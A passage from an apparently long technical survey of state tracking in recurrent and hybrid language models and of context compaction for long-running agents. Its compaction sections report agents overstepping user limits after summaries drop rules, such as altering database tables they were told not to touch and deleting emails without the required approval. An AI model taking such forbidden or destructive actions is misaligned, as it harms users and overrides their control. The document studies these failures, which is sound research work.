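| Tokens generated per millisecond | 1.0 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

The models are almost equal at predicting text and at common-sense questions, which have short prompts. They differ mainly when the answer has to come from the prompt. An average over many kinds of text can therefore hide a large loss of recall.

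### Recurrence that does not track state

State-space models update a state with every input, but Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that S4 and Mamba are limited in much the same way as transformers at tracking state. Fixed-depth circuits in the class TC0 can simulate both kinds of model, so if TC0 is smaller than NC1, as conjectured, neither kind can compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations of five objects.

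The restrictions on A are the cause. In Mamba, A is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state separately and can't move the contents of one slot to another, as swapping two cups requires. In S4, A is the same for every token, so it can't depend on the event.

In experiments, S4, Mamba and transformers did not learn to compose permutations with a fixed number of layers, but a simple recurrent network learned the task with one layer. When Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal let a full matrix A depend on the input, a single state-space layer also learned it and could still be trained in parallel.

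### DeltaNet and program traces

Siems and colleagues tested a recurrent design called DeltaNet, which updates its state matrix H as follows:

H_i = (I − β k kᵀ) H_(i−1) + β k vᵀ

Here k is a key of length 1, v is a value, β is a number computed from the token, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. With β = 1, the network replaces whatever it had stored under k with v. If a report moves a meeting from 3 p.m. to 4 p.m., DeltaNet can replace the old time, whereas linear attention would add the two values together.

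The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1. Allowing β up to 2 makes it possible to swap the contents of slots. For example, in a state with two slots, if the key k is (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix I − β k kᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which exchanges the contents of the two slots.

Siems and colleagues used their code version of the permutation task to compare the original and extended DeltaNet with a transformer, each with 280 million weights. The training texts were logs of Python sessions in which up to 64 commands rearranged five variables, with occasional print commands. The extended DeltaNet learned to track the variables and stayed reliable on longer sessions in all five runs. The original DeltaNet and the transformer did not learn to track them.

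In the extended network, one head in layer 12 almost always set β close to 2. Limiting that head to the original range greatly reduced the network's accuracy, while limiting any other head in the layer made no difference.

Real programs often don't show everything that happens when they run. If a program swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, a reader has to consider both orders possible until a print command rules one out. The reader must then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. A linear update can set a probability to zero but can't do this rescaling, so the total shrinks each time an order is ruled out. If every print command rules out half of the remaining probability, only about a millionth is left after 20 of them. Siems and colleagues show that this can happen on suitably chosen sequences, and that a linear recurrent network can therefore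 be worse at such tracking than a nonlinear one.

### Errors that a linear update cannot correct

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, found a weakness in linear recurrent networks that appears even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a network represents a light as 0 when off and 1 when on. Pressing the switch twice leaves the light as it was, so the two updates together must keep 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The only function of the form f(h) = ah + b that does this is f(h) = h, so a state of 0.1 that should be 0 stays at 0.1. A curved function could keep 0 and 1 in place and pull 0.1 back towards 0.

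Small errors therefore add up until the network can no longer tell the states apart. The theorem does not say how soon this happens, so Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 events and tested them on up to 1,000. The table shows the longest sequences on which two-layer networks were still at least 90% accurate, using the best of many training runs:

| Network | Odd or even | Counter that wraps at six | Three shuffled cups |
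|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | not learned |
| Mamba-3 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Recurrent network whose gates depend only on the input | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Classic nonlinear recurrent network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Gated DeltaNet adds a factor that lets old information fade. A related layer from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, got the same results. One of the linear networks completed the cups task with 1,000 events, so the accumulated error can be small enough not to matter at a given length.

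The classic network succeeded because the effect of each update depends on the state itself. This dependence also prevents a computer from combining the updates in pairs, so a straightforward implementation has to process tokens one at a time during training. However, Siems and colleagues cite recent work on training nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel.

### The Recurrent Looped Transformer

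*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) combines a nonlinear recurrence with ordinary attention. It splits a transformer's layers into two groups. The lower layers, the encoder, process all known tokens in parallel and store keys and values for them. The upper layers, the decoder, take the tokens in order. At each token, a gate mixes the encoder's output with the decoder's final vector from the previous token. The last layer's result thus reaches an earlier layer at the next token without first being converted to text.

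The decoder's own fixed-size state consists of one vector and a short window of recent keys and values. The encoder's store still grows with the text, so the network can still look things up but lacks the memory savings of a purely recurrent network.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks to track five objects through a series of swaps, using 32 operations in training and 256 in testing. The new design, with four encoder and four decoder layers, gave the correct final order 97% of the time. An eight-layer transformer scored 0.85%, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible orders. At 512 operations, the new design averaged 56%, with large differences between training runs. After training on sequences of at most 40 bits, a version with three decoder layers also classified 256-bit sequences as odd or even without error, while the transformer did no better than guessing.

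The result on five objects applies only to single swaps. When each event could be any of the 120 permutations of the objects, every version stayed close to chance. DeltaNet learned such permutations from program traces, but that network was about ten times as large and was trained with a different signal. The design was also no better than the transformer at adding numbers longer than those in training.

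This design prevents the model from training on all the tokens of a text in parallel. With four decoder layers, a 1,000-token training text takes about 4,000 layer computations in sequence, compared with eight in an ordinary eight-layer transformer. The model also has to read a prompt one token at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover some speed by passing the state on only once every four tokens, so that the decoder could process each group of four in parallel. Training steps ran 2.3 times as fast on an ordinary processor. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 99% on the odd-or-even task at 64 bits, but from 100% to 20% on the swaps at 64 operations. Removing the feedback made training steps more than four times as fast but reduced accuracy on both tasks to chance. The researchers suggest training mostly with large groups and shrinking them towards the end, but they have not tested this.

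### Where the recurrence runs

Mozer and colleagues sort recurrent designs by the direction of the recurrence and by how many tokens each recurrent step covers. The recurrence can run through the depth of the network, along the sequence of tokens, or both.

| Direction | Several tokens per step | One token per step | Several steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | looped transformer | Recirculation | no example found |
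| Sequence | block-recurrent transformer | linear attention, Mamba, DeltaNet | DeltaProduct |
| Both | recurrent memory transformer | feedback transformer | COCONUT |

A block-recurrent transformer passes a state from one block of tokens to the next. DeltaProduct applies several DeltaNet updates for each token. In a feedback transformer, lower layers read what higher layers computed for earlier tokens. COCONUT can produce several latent thoughts before it reads the next token. The Recurrent Looped Transformer belongs with the feedback transformer when it passes its state on at every token, and with the recurrent memory transformer when it passes it on every four tokens.

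With a fixed number of loops, a looped transformer can track a state through only a limited number of events, because each loop processes all positions together. A network with eight layers and four loops has the same serial depth as one with 32 layers. As in an ordinary transformer, each event moves the state up at least one layer until no layers are left. Adding loops raises this limit but increases the computation per token. In the Recurrent Looped Transformer, by contrast, the serial path gets longer with every token while the work in each layer stack stays the same.

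A looped network can also fail because it lacks working space. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a network to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles by applying a single layer up to 18 times. It solved 2.5% of them. With eight extra tokens as working space, it solved 57%. Other looped designs solve Sudoku without such tokens, so the need is specific to this network.

Mozer and colleagues conclude that a network can track any kind of state indefinitely only if it processes tokens in order during training. DeltaNet is a partial exception, because it trains in parallel and can compose permutations, but the accumulating errors that Chung and colleagues found suggest that it loses some accuracy as a result.

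### Models that mix attention with recurrent layers

Several developers combine recurrent layers, which are good at updating a state, with attention, which is good at looking things up. Merrill, Li and colleagues list Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next from 2025, and Qwen 3.5 from 2026. Their own model, Olmo Hybrid, comes from the non-profit research institute Ai2. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) announced five smaller hybrids, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, for researchers who study how language models learn.

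Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion weights and repeats a pattern of three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. The recurrent layers replace layers that, in the earlier model Olmo 3, attended only to the last 4,096 tokens. Each of those earlier layers needed 16 MB for its keys and values, while a recurrent layer needs about 1 MB at any sequence length. Merrill, Li and colleagues stress that they had reasons besides saving memory. They prove that a hybrid can solve problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. For example, a program might store a long list, change an index many times, and then print the item at that index. The model has to track the index as it changes and still be able to look up items in the list.

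*Olmo Hybrid* also reports that its hybrid model matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of that gain came from a different way of handling positions. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, and at 4,000 tokens Olmo 3 was slightly better. The comparison is also weak evidence about models with full attention in every layer, because three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to recent text.

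*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) finds that the hybrid's advantage in predicting tokens is largest on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and disappears when the next token is a copy of earlier text. The hybrid predicts opening brackets better, while the transformer predicts closing ones better. These results are consistent with the two kinds of layer doing different jobs, but they do not prove that state tracking causes the gains.

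Merrill, Li and colleagues gave their recurrent layers the extended range of β that makes swaps possible. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use Gated DeltaNet without that range, so their recurrent layers cannot use the mechanism that let DeltaNet track five variables. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) studies a design close to Qwen3-Next and proves that mixing recurrent and attention layers can shorten the written reasoning that some problems need. Unlike the limit on pure attention in *Olmo Hybrid*, this result does not depend on the conjecture about circuits.

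### MiniMax returns to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax used a linear attention mechanism called Lightning Attention in MiniMax-01 but returned to full attention in its M2 model, according to LMSYS (2025). MiniMax (2025) said that forms of attention that use less computation could not yet reliably beat full attention in a commercial system, though it was still working on them.

VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax chose full attention for M2 because, in tests during development, methods that needed less compute badly hurt multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several separate pieces of information. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* add that MiniMax also tried mixing full attention with sliding windows, then kept full grouped-query attention in all 62 layers.

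MiniMax's decision does not contradict the Olmo Hybrid results. MiniMax compared full attention with designs that need less compute in a large commercial model, while Ai2 compared a hybrid with a smaller model that already used sliding windows in most layers. For M3, MiniMax chose a new form of sparse attention, an approach DeepSeek also uses.

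## Replacing old history with summaries and notes

A recurrent network keeps its state small through its architecture. A program that runs an ordinary transformer can do something similar by editing the text the model reads. Agents depend on this. An agent is a model that repeatedly requests an action from a tool, such as a search engine or code editor, reads the result, and decides what to do next. The program adds every request and result to the token history. At 5,000 tokens per step, an agent fills a window of a million tokens after 200 steps. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that agents can now work on a single task for several hours.

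### Searches that end too early

Many agents fail long before they fill the context window. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models questions that can take dozens of web searches to answer. The models had context windows of about 200,000 or 256,000 tokens and could take up to 100 turns.

On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 53% of Qwen3.5's runs and 58% of GLM-4.7's ended with the model either giving up or giving a wrong answer that it had described as unconfirmed in its reasoning. No run on these questions hit the context window or turn limit. Confident wrong answers were more common early on, while giving up and guessing became more common as the history grew.

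Hard questions also take longer, so the length of the history may not be the cause. Xia and colleagues therefore grouped the questions by how often a model solved them in five attempts. Giving up and guessing were common failures even on questions that the model usually got right. Among runs of similar length, these failures were generally more frequent when more of the steps had been unproductive. The record of failed attempts seems to discourage further searching. Telling the model to keep searching lowered GLM-4.7's rate of these failures only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

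### The compaction rule

Compaction replaces older history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write it as a rule. Let z_t be the text that the agent conditions on at step t, a_t its action, and o_t the result. Then

z_(t+1) = z_t + a_t + o_t, if this fits into a budget of B tokens,
z_(t+1) = C(z_t + a_t + o_t), if it does not.

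Here + joins texts, and C is the compressor, a language model instructed to summarise. After a compaction, the summary is the only record of the earlier steps left in the agent's history, and the next compaction summarises that summary.

Programs usually keep the original instructions and the last step or two word for word, and they often compact well before the window is full. According to *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

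The rule has the same form as a recurrent network's update, except that the state is text. An ordinary transformer's state grows with every token, and compaction limits that growth. A summary of 2,000 tokens holds at most about 34,000 bits, whereas a single recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid can hold almost nine million. Like a recurrent network, the compressor has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. But people can read and correct a text state.

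### Losing a rule in two compactions

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a web shop's sales report. A few messages later, she adds that the agent must not change the database tables, because the warehouse software reads them too. The agent finds a slow query, edits report.py, and runs tests until its history reaches the token budget.

The first summary contains the goal, the slow query, the edits, the test results and the words "avoid changing the tables for now". That wording is already weaker than the developer's, and her reason is missing. The agent then makes the report a third faster by storing some results for reuse. At the second compaction, the compressor reads the first summary and the newer steps, none of which involved the tables. Its new summary leaves out the remark about the tables and proposes adding a column as the next step. The agent adds the column, and the warehouse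 software stops working.

The agent could always reopen report.py, so its edits were never at risk, but the developer's rule existed only in the conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports this difference in real agents. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth, but the goal and the agent's progress survived.

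*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that tidies an inbox and needs the user's approval before deleting emails. In 100 sessions, it made no unapproved deletions before its history was compacted at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards it made them in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the rule was missing from the summary. When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell only to 13.

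A before-and-after comparison can't show whether shortening the history caused the agent to start deleting emails or whether it would have done so at that stage anyway. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates these possibilities and finds that models overstepped their limits much more often only when the shortened history left out the constraints.

### Other ways to shorten the history

Compaction is one of several methods, which differ mainly in what the agent can get back:

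| Method | What stays in the history | Can the agent recover the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | a summary and the latest steps | only what also exists elsewhere, such as in files |
| Truncation | the latest steps | only what also exists elsewhere |
| Clearing tool results | requests and messages, without old results | often, by using the tool again |
| Notes in files | whatever the agent opens | only what it wrote down |
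| Retrieval | passages that a search brings back | yes, if the search finds them |
| Delegation | another model instance's final report | usually not |

Notes work like the private notepad in the Hangman experiments, except that an agent often has to decide when to write and reread them. Retrieval stores the full history outside the window, so nothing is lost, but *Slipstream* points out that a search can fetch the wrong passage when many are similar. In delegation, a main agent gives part of the task to a second instance, which works with its own history and returns only the outcome.

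All of these change the list of tokens the model reads, while merging entries in the KV cache, as DeepSeek-V4 does, leaves that list unchanged. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) describe a system between the two that turns older text into vectors and lets an agent expand a passage when it needs the exact words.

### Seven methods on long searches

Xia and colleagues compared seven methods on three sets of search questions. Three summarise the history, one when it reaches a fixed length, one every ten turns, and one when half of the last ten steps made no progress. Two clear old tool results, and another combines clearing with summaries. The seventh, FoldAgent, is a form of delegation. The accuracy figures are averages over the three sets, and the last column gives Qwen3.5's average number of tool calls on BrowseComp.

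| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3.5 | Accuracy, GLM-4.7 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 51.8 | 21.7 |
| Summary at a fixed length | 59.3 | 60.4 | 57.7 |
| Summary every ten turns | 60.7 | 58.2 | 53.7 |
| Summary when progress stalls | 59.3 | 60.3 | 53.4 |
| Clear all but the latest tool result | 60.3 | 59.5 | 40.8 |
| Keep results of the last three turns | 60.1 | 59.9 | 40.5 |
| Keep results of the last three turns, plus summaries | 62.9 | 60.2 | 46.8 |
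| Delegation | 64.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |

Every method beat keeping the full history, but also led to much more searching. Summarising the history at a fixed length cut the share of Qwen3.5's BrowseComp runs that ended in giving up or guessing wrongly from 53.4% to 2.4%. But 38% of the runs ended without any answer, presumably because they ran out of turns, and accuracy rose only from 35.0% to 46.6%. Summarising at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000 led to more searching and fewer guesses, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

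Xia and colleagues conclude that these methods work by getting the model to explore further. They also got more exploration without editing the history, by running the plain agent eight times per question, discarding runs that ended in giving up or an uncertain answer, and taking a majority vote. This raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy to 69.4%. With the same number of tool calls, the best editing method still did better on two of the three sets, but the plain agent did as well or better on the third. Part of the apparent benefit of a shorter history therefore comes from the extra exploration.

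Delegation was the best method for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7. The main agent has to decide when to hand over a task and how to describe it, and Xia and colleagues suggest that delegation helps only models that are already strong agents. The researchers chose four open-weight models because closed models usually hide the reasoning needed to classify the failures.

### Resuming successful runs from a summary

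*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measures the damage from a single compaction. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts: 79 BrowseComp searches, 96 real software bugs from the SWE-bench test, and 25 office tasks with files and tools. The researchers stopped one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, and one of 12 models summarised the history in about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with its files and the rest of its environment as they were at that point. It could take only as many actions as the successful run had left.

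The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The drop from 100% probably overstates the effect of the summaries, because a continuation failed if it needed even one more action than the original run. The bug fixes also had short histories, averaging 8,800 tokens, which an agent would not normally need to compact.

Searches and bug fixes moved in opposite directions as the compaction came later. To find out why, Chen and colleagues also ran the bug-fixing agent with no summary at all, once with its half-finished files and once with the original ones:

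| Compaction after | Searches, with summary | Bug fixes, with summary | Bug fixes, edited files only | Bug fixes, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of steps | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% of steps | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% of steps | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

The edited files preserve most of the progress on a bug, so the agent can continue even without a summary. With the earliest compaction, the summary added nothing. With later compaction, it added about 14 points, perhaps because it then also covered ideas the agent had tried and rejected. The evidence from a search exists only in the history, so later compaction puts more of it at risk.

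When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done, and it often ran out of actions. When a summary presented a guess as a fact, the agent was more likely to stop early with a wrong result.

### Summaries that add as well as omit

*Slipstream* attributes about 90% of compaction failures in its tests to omissions. In one search, three candidates remained, and the summary listed only the two wrong ones. The other failures involved invented or altered content. In one case, a user wanted an agent to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The agent had already finished the edits, but the summary's instruction was to remove the function everywhere, and the tests then failed.

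Some additions come from the instructions given to the compressor. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as facts. The compressor then has to make plans, and the agent can't tell which entries are plans and which came from a tool. In summaries from the agent OpenClaw, up to 68% of the open to-do items had no basis in any tool result or earlier summary.

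In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded the next step as sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific summary entry. This doesn't prove that the agent would have succeeded with the full history, because it fails some tasks even then. But deleting unsupported entries from the summaries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%.

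### Repeated compression and unstable results

An agent may go off track over many summaries even if a single summary works well. Min and colleagues studied this with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The apps keep their data, so an agent can look up a fact again after losing it.

The agent attempted each task twice. With the full history, it solved 94.0% of the test tasks at least once and 77.4% both times, so the outcome differed between runs for about 17% of tasks. With OpenClaw's compaction prompt and a budget of 4,096 tokens, it solved 83.3% at least once and 59.5% both times, and the outcome differed for 24%. Compaction made the agent unable to solve some tasks and less consistent on others. The decline was steeper on longer tasks.

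To isolate the cause, the researchers stopped runs at 590 compactions, restored the apps to the same state, and let the agent continue with either the recent steps in full or the new summary. With the summary, the next action failed more often, by about one extra failure in every nine continuations, and the agent repeated more of its earlier requests. Min and colleagues suggest that a summary can preserve the facts but still obscure where the agent is in the task.

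In the first set of tasks, dropping the oldest steps did as well as summarising at every budget except the smallest, probably because the agent could look things up again. On the separate test tasks, however, summarising did better, with 71.4% against 63.7%.

Summaries are also unpredictable. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu et al., 2026) tested how four models summarise histories of different lengths. On average, a history of 2,048 tokens produced a summary of 981 tokens (48% of the original), while one of 98,304 tokens produced only 3,015 (3%). Asking for a "very detailed" summary barely changed its length. When the models summarised the same text ten times, the summaries varied more in length and content as the input grew. Two runs of the same agent can therefore continue with noticeably different memories.

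### Training models to write better summaries

In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), researchers kept the working agent the same and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent fixed between 49.0% and 55.5% of software bugs, depending on which model wrote the summaries. The researchers then trained models to both do the work and write the summaries. During training, the model works on a coding task, summarises its history when the budget runs low, and continues. If it solves the task, the reward strengthens the tokens of both its summaries and its actions. Summaries get no separate score, because the researchers doubt that anyone could specify in advance which details will matter.

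The table shows the percentage of tasks that GLM-4.5-Air solved. Every test run used compaction. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Further training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, no reward for summaries | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, reward for summaries | 66.4 | 26.2 |

During training, summaries grew longer and more detailed when they were rewarded, and shorter when they were not. The model trained with compaction also beat one trained without it on a 160,000-token window, which scored 64.0 and 22.1. But the model with compaction could compact up to three times with a limit of 80,000 tokens, which gave it as many as 320,000 tokens to work with, so the comparison favours compaction.

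GLM-5.2's developers used this method in its training. In CompAct-Bench, GLM-5.2 ranked ninth of the 12 summarisers, with average results on bug fixes and poor results on searches. One possible reason is that the method trains a model on coding tasks and on summaries that it will read itself, while CompAct-Bench gives the summaries to a different model.

One reward at the end of a long task gives little information about any single summary. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal. After a compaction, the model calculates two probabilities for each token it writes, one from the summary and one from the full history. Training rewards summaries that keep the two sets of probabilities close, and also adjusts later actions towards the full-history probabilities. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, this added 4.6 points on searches and 4.3 on bug fixes, compared with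 training on task success alone.

The method assumes that models behave better with the full history than with a summary. That is plausible at the 32,000 tokens Jiang and colleagues used, but Xia and colleagues found that a long record of failed searches makes models quit, and a faithful summary of those failures could do the same.

### Whether to keep the history whole

The argument for keeping everything is based on the losses described above. On AppWorld, Min and Chen found that GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of tasks with its full history, 76.8% with ordinary summaries and 53.2% when the program kept only the latest steps. The full histories peaked at only about 12,500 tokens on average, so these results show how much performance is lost by compacting when there is no need to. Million-token windows and smaller KV caches let models postpone compaction much longer. Any edit also forces the model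 to reprocess the text after it instead of reusing the saved KV cache. In *Slipstream*'s tests, writing summaries took 26% to 44% of the total running time.

The case for curating is strongest for long histories with a lot of useless material. All seven methods helped in Xia and colleagues' searches, and the models in Chroma's tests answered better when given only the relevant parts of a chat history than when given all of it. But Chroma knew the question when it selected the relevant text, while a compressor has to choose what to keep without knowing the question.

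Better instructions can shrink the gap between summaries and the full history. Min and colleagues rewrote the compaction prompt automatically, favouring summaries that were followed by fewer failed or repeated actions. On AppWorld, the new prompt raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from the standard prompt's 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% for the full history. For Kimi-K2.7-Code, it raised the rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% for the full history. The researchers developed the prompt on other AppWorld tasks, so it may work less well outside AppWorld.

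Agents can also shorten the history without destroying it. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) tested a program that lets the model replace old tool results with short notes while the originals stay in an archive. The program never changes the user's instructions, so it can't lose a rule like the developer's. In a debugging session followed by an unrelated task, the final prompt had about 232,000 tokens instead of 912,000, and the estimated cost fell from about $4.38 to at most $1.44, but the work took 17% longer. The method saved nothing in another pair of runs, where the task was to develop an application, and an earlier test produced lower-quality work.
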